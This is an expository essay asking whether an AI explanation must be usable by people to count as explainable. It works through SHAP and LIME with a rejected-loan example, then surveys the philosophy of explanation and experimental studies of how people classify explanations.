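# Must an AI explanation be usable by people to count as explainable? Feature attributions and the dispute over definitions

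## Feature attributions and the dispute over what makes them explainable

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to help people understand why a model produced a given output. Many models are too large to understand by reading them. A deep neural network may use millions of numerical parameters to reach a diagnosis, and no single parameter means anything to a doctor. The usual remedy is feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls feature attribution the predominant paradigm of the field. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with XAI tools, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution, in 16 versions.

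Developers often call a model explainable because it comes with feature attribution scores. Researchers disagree about whether this is right when the people who receive the scores can do nothing with them. Some hold that a correct explanation counts even if nobody can use it, while others hold that it must be usable to explain anything. The definition matters in practice because rules on AI rely on similar terms. Haufe and colleagues quote the European AI Act as requiring high-risk systems "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately".

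### How LIME and SHAP produce the scores

Two methods, LIME and SHAP, come up constantly in this debate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of a single case, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results, using a limited number of inputs, and the coefficients are the scores. These scores describe the original model only in the neighbourhood of that one case. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of inputs because, they argued, nobody can take in hundreds of them at once. They also argued that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience, so research on feature attributions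 considered the reader from early on.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores a model's inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the inputs, and the payout is the gap between the model's output for a given case and its average output. The calculation starts from the average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Since the order can matter, it averages these changes over all orders. The scores add up exactly to the gap, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only one set of scores has this property together with two others: an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes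 more.

### A rejected loan application

Suppose a lender scores applicants by the rule

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments,

with income in tens of thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 4. The average applicant has an income of 5 and 1 missed payment, which gives 10 − 3 = 7. One applicant has an income of 4 and 3 missed payments, which gives 8 − 9 = −1, and the lender turns the application down.

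The SHAP calculation starts at an expected score of 7. Revealing the applicant's income lowers it to 8 − 3 = 5, a change of −2. Then revealing the missed payments lowers it to −1, a change of −6. In the opposite order, the missed payments lower the score from 7 to 1 and the income lowers it from 1 to −1, so each feature's change is the same. The attributions are therefore −2 for income and −6 for missed payments, which sum to −8, the total change from 7 to −1. For a linear rule like this one, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut, the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 for income and −3 × (3 − 1) = −6 for missed payments.

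These figures assume that the two inputs are independent, meaning that an applicant's income doesn't help predict the number of missed payments. Without that assumption, the SHAP values depend on which version of SHAP is used. Suppose applicants with an income of 4 average 2 missed payments, and applicants with 3 missed payments average an income of 4. A version of SHAP that accounts for this link gives −2.5 and −5.5, while a version that ignores it still gives −2 and −6. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) associates the name SHAP with the second version. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) go much further in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, where they regard the use of Shapley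 values in XAI as provably lacking in rigour. With independent inputs and a rule this short, though, anyone can check the scores by hand.

Now give the applicant the two scores and nothing else. A rejected applicant, as Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, observes, wants to know why the decision went that way and also what could be changed to get a different one. The lender's rule settles the second question easily:

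| Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | −1 | rejected |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | rejected |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | approved |

With the same income, the applicant would have been approved with 1 missed payment but not with 2. The applicant cannot work this out from the SHAP values of −2 and −6, even knowing that the average score is 7 and the approval mark is 4. Suppose a second lender has the same approval mark but uses the rule 9 + 2 × income − 6 × missed payments, and its average applicant has an income of 5 and 2 missed payments. The average score there is also 7, and the same applicant again scores −1, with SHAP values of −2 and −6. Yet at the second lender, 2 missed payments would have given 9 + 8 − 12 = 5, which is enough for approval. The same attribution is correct for both lenders, but the answer to the applicant's question differs between them, so no reader could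 recover the answer from the attribution.

The applicant learns from the attribution scores that, measured from the average, missed payments lowered the model's score three times as much as income did. This is true and possibly interesting, but it doesn't answer the question about approval.

### Correct and plausible

In this debate, correctness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Many papers call it faithfulness or fidelity. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two, and argued that an explanation can easily have one without the other.

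If the lender swapped the scores by mistake and sent out −6 for income and −2 for missed payments, many applicants would believe the wrong explanation, since a low income is a familiar reason for refusal. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe the opposite case, an attribution for a cancer scan that highlights the hospital's name printed on the image. This is absurd as a reason for a diagnosis, but it is faithful to the model, which had picked up on the hospital instead of the disease. Anyone who rejected the explanation because it looked absurd would miss the model's fault. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They suggest that such an explanation may be the worst case when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

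Checking correctness is trivial for the loan rule because the rule is in plain view. Researchers can't observe a large network's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring inputs and seeing whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also want correctness judged by degree rather than as yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They ask for a way to say when an explanation is correct enough for a given purpose.

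Haufe and colleagues use the word more strictly. For the purposes they discuss, an input should receive a score only if it is statistically linked to the real-world outcome the model is meant to predict. In the loan case, they would want to know both whether missed payments affected the model's score and whether they are linked to default. This requirement concerns the data as well as the model, and it goes beyond faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

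*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correctness, which describes the explanation, from understanding, which describes the user's state. Correctness is a property of the explanation on either definition of explainability. The definitions differ over whether "explainability" should refer to correctness or to understanding.

### Two definitions of "explainable"

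The rivalry is easiest to state using necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. At the first lender, an income of at least 2 is necessary for approval, because anyone who earns less scores below 4 even with no missed payments. It is not sufficient, because an income of 2 with 1 missed payment scores only 1. An income of at least 5 with no more than 2 missed payments is sufficient, because the score is then at least 4. It is not necessary, because someone with an income of 4 and 1 missed payment also gets the loan.

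The same distinction applies to "explainable" as to "approved". A property-based definition counts a system as explainable if its explanations have certain features, such as correctness or brevity, whoever reads them. A use-based definition counts a system as explainable only if its intended readers can use its explanations for a specified task. The first makes the listed features sufficient, whereas the second makes use necessary but allows further requirements, perhaps including correctness.

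The loan attribution is correct and only two numbers long. A property-based definition that requires correctness and brevity therefore counts the lender's system as explainable. A use-based definition that requires applicants to be able to work out what would have led to approval does not. The two verdicts cannot both be right, and no further fact about the lender would reconcile them. But the use-based verdict depends on the specified task. If the task were only to name the input that lowered the score most, the same two numbers would be enough.

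Few authors hold either definition in its bare form. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, work with properties throughout, though they claim less than sufficiency for them. They treat shortness as necessary for an interpretable explanation, on the ground that people can read and remember only so much text, and they say plainly that it is not sufficient. Necessity is all they need, because their aim is to prove something impossible, and it is enough to rule out one thing that an interpretable explanation would require. What they prove is that when a model performs well in a sufficiently complex environment, any completely faithful explanation of its whole behaviour must be long. So someone who defines explainability by correctness and brevity together will, for such models, have to settle for less than complete correctness. (An attribution for a single output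 escapes the result by describing only a sliver of the model's behaviour.)

Haufe and colleagues are also mostly on the property-based side. They want formal criteria of correctness, which researchers would check by mathematical analysis and on artificial data where the right answer is known. But their procedure begins by finding out what information users need, so users help choose the criteria, although their reactions do not decide whether an explanation meets them. Moshkovitz and colleagues lean away from the property-based side. They say that explainability is not a property of the model alone, and they treat faithfulness as usually necessary but not sufficient, since a correct explanation can still be too coarse to give any insight.

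Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the clearest use-based definition in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They compare an explanation to a signal, and hold that a claim of explainability needs confirmation that somebody received the signal and understood it correctly. This definition requires demonstrated use, shown by a test with readers. A weaker use-based definition would require only possible use. Under the weaker definition, a lender's claim that applicants could use its explanations if they tried might be true even if nobody had checked.

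### The explanation, the system and the method

The dispute arises partly because people apply the word "explainable" to different things. In the loan case, the explanation is the pair of scores, −2 and −6. The method is SHAP. The system is the lender's scoring rule, together with any means it has of explaining itself. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) collects four published definitions that begin "S is explainable if and only if". In three of them, a system S is explainable if it can, by some means M, produce an explanation E for a target group. These three definitions therefore depend heavily on what counts as an explanation. One definition of explanation that the paper compares requires an explanation to make any representative of the target group understand the matter. Under that requirement, a system is explainable only if it can produce explanations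 that give any such reader that understanding.

The verdicts on an explanation, a system and a method can differ. The explanation −2 and −6 fails the applicant, but the system can still be explained, because the lender could print its rule and anyone able to multiply by 3 could then find the answer. Lundberg and Lee concede the general point in the paper that introduced SHAP: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The method might also still help a different reader, or the same reader with a different question. A developer who says that a model is explainable because it comes with SHAP is drawing a conclusion about a system from a fact about a method, and that step needs an argument. SHAP's uniqueness proof does not supply one, because it concerns how the scores divide the gap and does not address readers.

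Leue and colleagues add that the system that explains need not be the system someone wants explained. For example, a phone app may explain why a coffee machine ignored an order. A lender could likewise make its scoring rule easier to explain, without changing the rule, by attaching a better explanation system to it.

### Explainable to whom

Published definitions also differ on who the explanation is for. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) begin their definition with "Given an audience" and describe explainable AI as AI that "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". They considered defining it simply as AI that produces explanations about its functioning, but found that this left out the purpose. In their view, which details are useful and whether they make anything clear depends entirely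 on the audience.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, specifies the audience. He uses "explainability" for explanation "for ordinary humans", especially the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions, and this explanation is typically nontechnical. He calls explanation for scientists and AI researchers "interpretability". Under the first definition, the attribution in the loan case could make the lender's system explainable to its engineers but not to its applicants. Under Chalmers's usage, success with the engineers would count as interpretability, and failure with the applicants would count directly against explainability.

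A definition can name an audience without requiring that the audience be able to use the explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not say whether "to make its functioning clear" describes an aim or an achievement. Zhong treats it as an aim, defining explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable, whether or not the recipient understands it. Leue and colleagues require achievement, at least in part, because they define an explanation as information that contributes to understanding. The loan letter could therefore meet Zhong's definition if the lender intended it to make the decision understandable, but it would meet Leue and colleagues' definition only if it improved the applicant's understanding of the decision.

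One can also avoid arguing over the word. Gilpin and colleagues allow that an output that does not suit its user may well be an "explanation", but not a useful one. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) makes a related distinction between explanation evidence and explanation communication. It counts attribution scores as evidence because reading them takes expertise and some knowledge of the context. On this view, −2 and −6 are sound evidence that nobody has yet turned into an answer for the applicant. This seems a fair description of the loan letter, though it leaves open whether a system that provides only evidence should be called explainable.

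### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

The dispute over definitions is accompanied by a practical dispute over evidence, whose terms come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). The paper defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and divides the ways of testing for it into three categories.

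Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task. If a tool is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers test whether doctors catch more errors when they diagnose with it. An important comparison is how well the same people do with explanations written by other humans. The lender could run such a test by sending attributions to rejected applicants and following their later applications. This would be slow and costly, but it would directly test whether the explanations serve their purpose.

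Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task, so that volunteers can stand in for specialists. Participants might see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and its explanation and try to predict the model's output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, which is almost exactly what the rejected applicant asks.

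Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores an explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few inputs it mentions or how closely it tracks the model. The loan attribution would do very well because it mentions only two inputs and its scores sum exactly to the gap. On counterfactual simulation, however, participants who received only those two scores would have to guess.

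Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional tests most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the stand-in measures something worthwhile, and possibly also where a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Most of the field has not waited for such experiments. Baer and colleagues describe an XAI community that relies heavily on functional evaluation and assumes, mostly without testing it, that better functional scores mean better human understanding. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. In defence of functional tests, Haufe and colleagues argue that human judgement is important but insufficient on its own, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that rests on a pattern nobody has noticed yet, and may accept a wrong one that fits what the expert already believed.

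## Whether an explanation must be understood by someone

Philosophers of science debated whether an explanation must be understood by someone long before anyone wanted to explain a neural network, and for several decades most of them thought it need not be. Carl Hempel, whose work set the terms of the debate from the 1940s on, held that whether something is an explanation does not depend on anyone's state of mind. This view is called anti-psychologism. According to the opposing view, psychologism, an explanation is defined at least partly by its tendency to produce understanding.

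### Hempel and the explanation nobody can follow

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argue that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. For example, all copper expands when heated, this rod is copper, and somebody heated it, so the rod expanded. The premises must be true, the deduction must need at least one law, and the conclusion must follow. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological or D-N model ("nomological" means having to do with laws). None of these conditions requires anyone to understand the explanation, so a deduction that meets them counts as an explanation even if everyone finds it baffling. In this respect the D-N model resembles a property-based definition of explainability.

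Hempel was partly answering critics who thought explanation had no useful role in science because it was only a feeling of familiarity or empathy that varied from person to person. Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be* (2012), recount his replies. Newton's law of gravitation explained things when it was new and unfamiliar. Historians explain the actions of paranoiacs, with whom most readers cannot empathise. Since an explanation can succeed without familiarity or empathy, neither feeling is what makes it an explanation.

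Understanding is more than a feeling of familiarity, but Hempel and Oppenheim also had an argument against requiring it in this fuller sense. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding* (2020), present the argument as a dilemma. If understanding is a subjective feeling, science should not require it. If it is objective, then understanding something is just knowing a D-N explanation of it, so adding understanding to the definition of explanation changes nothing. The objective half of the argument works only if nobody can say what understanding is without referring to explanation.

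More recent anti-psychologists often appeal to descriptions that are too complex for anyone to follow. Braverman and colleagues mention two. J. D. Trout's is a passage of text that describes how a species formed, and Carl Craver's is a computer simulation of the human nervous system. Both go far beyond what human memory and attention can handle. The argument from such cases has three steps:

1. A complete and correct description of this kind explains its subject.
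2. No human being can follow it, so it gives nobody any understanding.
3. Therefore something can be an explanation without giving anybody understanding.

The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about step 1. A critic can say that a perfect simulation of a nervous system just leaves us with two things we don't understand. An anti-psychologist can answer that the description already contains all the facts about how the species formed, and that it would be odd if those facts explained nothing until somebody with a better memory was born. Both points are somewhat persuasive, but they mostly restate the disagreement.

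Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by using "explanation" for things in the world. On this "ontic" use, the explanation of a fire is the faulty wiring itself, and the investigator's report only represents it. Sheredos notes that if calling such things the "actual" explanations means only that they exist independently of minds, the claim is true by stipulation if it is true at all. The ontic use also helps little with AI, because an attribution score represents what a model did, and we still have to ask what makes a representation explanatory.

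Anti-psychologists can want scientists to understand the world and still deny that this understanding is what makes a description an explanation. Henk de Regt read Trout as denouncing understanding as "irrelevant, if not dangerous", but *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2022) calls this a fundamental misinterpretation.

### Explaining to somebody

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) begins with what people do when they explain. "The road was icy" carries the same information whether it is a warning, an excuse or an explanation of a crash, and the speaker's intention determines which it is. Nickel singles Achinstein out for analysing explanation as a distinctive kind of speech act (something one does by speaking, like promising) that does not reduce to conveying a distinctive kind of information. As Gaszczyk summarises the view in *Helping others to understand*,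 to explain something is to communicate about it with the intention of making it understandable, which for Achinstein means giving the audience the relevant knowledge. On this view, a lecturer who speaks with that intention has explained the subject even if no one in the room understands it.

Wilkenfeld, in *Functional explaining* (2014), objects that on Achinstein's account, a speaker with odd beliefs about what causes understanding will produce odd explanations. Someone who sincerely thought that humming helps people understand tax law would be explaining tax law by humming. Wilkenfeld grants that Achinstein might avoid this by requiring the speaker's beliefs to be reasonable. But an account based on intentions would still have to explain how listeners, who often recognise an explanation easily, keep track of what speakers intend.

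Gaszczyk holds that a proper explanation puts its audience in a position to understand, and that it may do so with simplifications the speaker knows to be false, as when a scientist explains something to a child. Putting the audience in that position is a norm for explaining well, and people can break it. An explanation that helps nobody is defective but still an explanation, just as a false assertion is still an assertion. Someone who finds a feature attribution useless can therefore criticise it without denying that it is an explanation, much as Gilpin and colleagues do.

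Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question whose meaning depends on context. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam, and not Eve, ate it, why he ate the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it instead of keeping it. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. Context also determines what kind of reason is relevant. One person who asks why blood circulates may want to hear about the pumping of the heart, and another about the body's need for oxygen.

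On this account, the audience matters because its interests help determine which question is being asked. But an answer to that question can be correct even if the asker doesn't understand it. Wilkenfeld therefore calls the account only "nominally pragmatic", meaning that it ultimately judges an explanation by its content. The account does neatly explain the rejected loan applicant's trouble. The two scores answer a question about departures from the average, but the applicant was asking what would have led to approval.

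*Scientific Explanation* (Angela Potochnik, 2022) requires an explanation to depict whatever in the world is responsible for the thing it explains, and to be able to create human understanding. Potochnik complains that most philosophical accounts ignore the audience or treat it as an afterthought. Craver's simulation could meet the first requirement but not the second. An unread paper that people could follow would meet both, because an explanation only has to be *able* to create understanding.

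### Wilkenfeld's functional explaining

Wilkenfeld defines explanations as the sorts of things that bring about understanding, given the right circumstances and the right sort of causal route. Wilkenfeld suggests that philosophers didn't agree on this simple definition decades ago because, for about 50 years, theories of explanation were far more sophisticated than theories of understanding. Anyone who defined explanation by understanding therefore risked reducing both to a feeling. Better theories of understanding now exist. On Wilkenfeld's own, to understand something is, roughly, to have a mental representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. This ability is neither a feeling nor the mere possession of a D-N explanation, so this account avoids Hempel and Oppenheim's dilemma.

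The account distinguishes the act of explaining from the explanation. The act must be intentional and must improve somebody's understanding. Any improvement is enough, so a new proof can explain a theorem to mathematicians who already understood it in another way. If nobody's understanding improves, no act of explaining has taken place, whatever the reason. Wilkenfeld's possible reasons include an audience that is being shot, an audience with conflicting beliefs, and an explanation that takes too much computation.

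An explanation, by contrast, is content that somebody could use in an explaining act, even if nobody has used it yet. Braverman and colleagues compare this kind of condition to being a solvent. A liquid that can dissolve salt is a solvent of salt even if it never dissolves any. In the same way, a proof in a lost notebook can be an explanation.

Wilkenfeld thinks people would call a false theory an explanation, though a bad one, if it would account for the phenomenon were it true, but would deny that someone who presented the theory had explained anything. For example, chemists once held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. On Wilkenfeld's account, the phlogiston theory can be an explanation of burning, even though no chemist ever explained burning with it.

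The distinction fits the use-based definitions of explainability quite well. Definitions that require demonstrated use, like that of Suh and colleagues, require evidence of successful acts of explaining, while those that require only possible use require explanations in Wilkenfeld's sense. Someone who accepts Wilkenfeld's account could therefore say that a system produces explanations but has never explained anything to anyone.

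Whether hyper-complex descriptions count as explanations on this account depends on what "could" covers. If a being with a vastly better memory counts as a possible audience, then Craver's simulation is an explanation, and Wilkenfeld agrees with the anti-psychologists about the case but for a different reason. If only present-day humans count, the simulation isn't an explanation. Wilkenfeld admits that the notion is permissive and that some explanations would work only in very narrow contexts, but thinks that people who share a context can usually tell whether a candidate is the kind of explanation they would value. A developer applying the account to an AI system would first have to say which readers count.

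The definition may also be circular. It requires the "right sort of causal route" to understanding in order to exclude freak cases, such as a blow to the head that happens to leave somebody understanding calculus. But if the right route is the one that goes through an explanation, the definition uses the word it is defining. Wilkenfeld would prefer to avoid this, but thinks a somewhat circular definition could still be illuminating.

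### Skow's dilemma

Bradford Skow attacks the link itself. Skow (2018), in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, discusses the popular idea that explanation is that which produces understanding, and argues that philosophers cannot use it to choose between theories of explanation. The argument goes as follows:

1. Philosophers use the idea as a test. They count it against a theory of explanation if the things it calls explanations do not produce understanding.
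2. "Explanation" can mean an answer to a why-question, or it can mean the speech act of explaining.
3. If it means an answer, the idea amounts to the claim that anyone who knows the answer to the question why X thereby understands why X. That claim is false.
4. If it means the speech act, the idea amounts to the claim that explaining why X invariably causes the audience to understand why X.
5. Theories of explanation aim only to say what it takes to be an answer to a why-question. They do not aim to say what it takes to give one by performing the speech act of explaining. A claim about the speech act is therefore useless for testing them.
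6. So the idea is either false or useless for the purpose.

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) gives an example of the falsehood in step 3. Somebody has often heard from reliable news sources that greenhouse gases are largely responsible for global warming, but has never thought about how they cause it. This person knows why the earth is warming, but could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Páez concludes that the person does not understand why the earth is warming.

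A defender of psychologism can object to step 3. Wilkenfeld requires only an improvement in understanding, and the person who has heard about greenhouse gases arguably understands a little more than somebody who blames the sun. Some answers also seem to produce understanding immediately. Gaszczyk cites Stephen Grimm's example of a person who asks why a colleague is late and hears "Traffic". But step 3 requires only one case in which a person knows the answer but lacks understanding, and most people would probably accept the global warming case as one.

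Step 2 looks more vulnerable, because it leaves out Wilkenfeld's reading. Wilkenfeld claims that an explanation is content that could produce understanding in the right circumstances, not that everyone who knows an explanation understands. "Because of greenhouse gases" could certainly produce understanding in a listener who knows some physics. But nearly every true answer would help somebody, so this test is not much use for choosing between theories, which was Skow's point. To make the test more selective, the defender has to name an audience, and then a theory passes or fails only relative to that audience.

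Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, keeps the two notions linked by defining understanding in terms of explanation, rather than the reverse. On his account, to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. The person in Páez's case knows the explanation without properly grasping it, so step 3 does not threaten Strevens's view. But an anti-psychologist could accept this account too, because it allows an explanation that nobody grasps to still be an explanation.

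That leaves step 5, a claim about what theories of explanation are for. It fits Hempel but not Achinstein, who set out to analyse the act of explaining. It fits explainable AI even less well. A hospital that asks for an explainable system presumably wants its doctors to understand something, so it needs a theory of explaining acts. "Explainable" also comes from the verb "explain", and something is explainable if somebody can explain it. Skow could grant all this and still insist that whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who understands it. That seems right, so a reader's puzzlement is not evidence that an explanation is incorrect, but it doesn't follow that a system deserves to be called explainable when all its readers are puzzled.

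### What people call an explanation

The hyper-complexity argument rests on the judgement that a description nobody can follow may still be an explanation. Philosophers usually assumed that other people shared this judgement. Waskan, Harmon, Horne and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in a series of experiments that Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe in detail.

Participants in the first experiment read about a scientist who builds a model of what causes gamma-ray bursts in a distant galaxy. In one version, the scientist comes to understand the cause through the model. In another, nobody has understood the cause yet, but a competent scientist who examined the model could. In the last, the model is too complex for anyone to gain understanding from it, but it has other virtues, such as predictive power. Participants rated their agreement that the model "constitutes an explanation". They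 agreed significantly more when somebody had actually understood than when understanding was merely possible or was impossible.

In later experiments, participants read a story that never called the model an explanation, then judged whether the model was likely to have provided one, given what they had read. Both laypeople and scientists endorsed this claim more often when the model had produced actual understanding. Waskan and colleagues concluded that people treat actual understanding as necessary. If so, people are stricter than Wilkenfeld's definition, which requires only content that somebody could use. However, lower agreement in the cases without understanding is weaker evidence for this conclusion than outright rejection would be.

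Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo also suggest that participants' answers may have depended on an objective property of the model rather than on understanding itself. In one of the later stories, the scientist achieves understanding by detecting "high-level (coarse-grained) structures and behavioral patterns" in the simulation. In the version where understanding is only possible, nobody has yet worked out the relevant high-level variables. Participants may have thought that a real explanation has to contain such patterns and taken the scientist's understanding as a sign that this one did.

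Braverman and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Waskan's, had earlier compared people with different amounts of scientific training. They analysed 683 responses from 259 people recruited online, who rated how much they agreed that a description or simulation was an explanation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The table gives most of the mean ratings.

| What the story said | Five or more college science courses | Fewer than five |
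|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and gives understanding | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Possibly accurate, and gives understanding | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Gives understanding, but later proves false | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Clear only to beings with better memory | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Text too complex for anyone | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| Simulation too complex for anyone | −0.37 | −0.61 |
| Text too exotic for anyone to conceive | −1.10 | −0.86 |

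Participants with less training rated all three incomprehensible items significantly below the accurate, comprehensible one. Those with more training rated only the exotic text significantly lower. Their lower ratings of the two hyper-complex items, which matter most for the philosophical argument, missed the strict significance threshold that Braverman and colleagues used because they were making 18 comparisons. For the hyper-complex text, this looks like a shortage of data, since the mean fell by 1.5 points but the comparison used only 26 responses for one item and 22 for the other. The more trained participants disagreed on average that the hyper-complex items were explanations, which is unfavorable to Trout and Craver but doesn't establish that scientists require intelligibility.

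The title's suggestion that accuracy may not be necessary is weaker still. It depends on the more highly trained group, whose ratings fell from 0.77 to 0.09 when the description proved false. That drop was not statistically significant in such a small sample. People with less training did rate false descriptions significantly lower.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo used a less direct test, based on the "side-effect effect." In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people judge a businessman who knowingly harms the environment in pursuit of profit to have harmed it intentionally, but do not judge one who knowingly helps it in the same way to have helped it intentionally. Later studies found that people also attribute more knowledge and belief to someone whose action breaks a norm. If breaking a norm also makes people more willing to say that somebody offered an explanation, their use of "explanation"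 probably depends on what they think is going on in somebody's mind.

Their first experiment, with 209 participants, confirmed that judgements of understanding show the effect. In the second, 292 participants read about a vice-president who tells a company's chairman how a new programme would cause a side effect. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the vice-president had offered an explanation. The average was 5.80 when the programme broke a norm and 5.46 when it complied with one. Their ratings of the chairman's understanding averaged 5.30 and 4.66. Answers to a control question, about whether a faulty audio recorder had caught the vice-president's words, did not differ significantly between the two cases.

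The effect is small. In a follow-up with 1,253 people, the explanation ratings were 5.26 and 4.94. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo also report a statistical analysis in which the norm affected judgements of explanation through judgements of understanding. The reverse route was not significant, but its confidence interval (−0.0065 to 0.2735) only just included zero.

The third experiment is more direct. Its 382 participants were told outright whether the vice-president and the chairman understood why the programme would harm the environment. The average agreement that the vice-president had offered an explanation was as follows:

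| | Chairman understood | Chairman did not |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president understood | 5.70 | 4.78 |
| Vice-president did not | 3.93 | 3.08 |

When understanding was settled in advance, breaking the norm no longer made a significant difference overall (4.40 against 4.33), which supports the idea that understanding had caused the effect. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo take their experiments to suggest that people count something as an explanation only when it causes understanding in its recipient. The chairman's understanding did raise the ratings, but the 4.78 in the table is evidence against "only". It is above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards saying that the vice-president had offered an explanation even though the chairman didn't understand.

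Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo were surprised that the speaker's understanding mattered more than the listener's, because Wilkenfeld's own account focuses on the audience. It is unclear how this applies to feature attributions, since a program produces the scores and the person who passes them on may not understand them either.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo concede that their results do not show how anyone *ought* to classify explanations, and that their stories concern everyday life, not science. They reply that an attempt to clarify a concept must eventually be checked against how people use it, or it may end up clarifying a different concept. This is a fair challenge to the hyper-complexity argument, insofar as that argument relies on what anyone would call an explanation. It does not affect an anti-psychologist who proposes a technical meaning because it is useful. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024),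 in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, recall that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for the method of replacing an imprecise everyday concept with a new and precise one. In physics, for example, someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and a survey of how people use the word "work" would not refute that. But other people will still take a technical term in its ordinary sense, so a company that calls its system explainable in Hempel's sense should not expect its customers to understand the word that way.

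### Páez on aiming at understanding

Andrés Páez accepts something like Hempel's standard for explanation and concludes that explainable AI should stop trying to meet it. Scientific explanations must be true; otherwise Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory would count as explanations. Finding a true explanation requires access to a thing's inner workings or to the full set of causes and probabilities that bear on it. Páez argues that researchers lack this access to opaque models such as deep neural networks. They can inspect the training data, the structure and every weight, and still be unable to trace a particular decision to its causes. What the field calls explanations are therefore not explanations in the traditional sense.

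Páez sets a looser standard of truth for understanding. A subway map helps passengers understand the network better by distorting the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels, but it still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's description of good scientific models as "true enough" for their purpose. Aiming at understanding also means considering the audience, since a doctor or a parole officer is not going to acquire a computer scientist's expertise. It also helps to separate explanation from trust, which depends partly on what people stand to lose.

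Páez puts LIME, a feature attribution method, among the methods that give only functional understanding, meaning that users grasp which inputs go with which outputs but not how the model gets from one to the other. Users can alter an input and watch the output change, but Páez thinks this gives them weak grounds for predicting other cases, and that what they learn may no longer hold when the data change. He prefers to give users a simpler stand-in for the whole model, such as a decision tree, provided they know where it is accurate and where it is not.

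Strevens would reject the whole strategy. If understanding why something happened means grasping a correct explanation of it, then people who cannot have a correct explanation cannot understand why it happened. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, yet it would be absurd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. But Newton's theory is almost exactly right about bridges. Páez also discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of a person who blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused, and who therefore doesn't understand why the house burned down. Because of such cases, some philosophers hold that an explanation's central claims must be true even if its details need not be, and Páez's subway map seems to fit this moderate position well.

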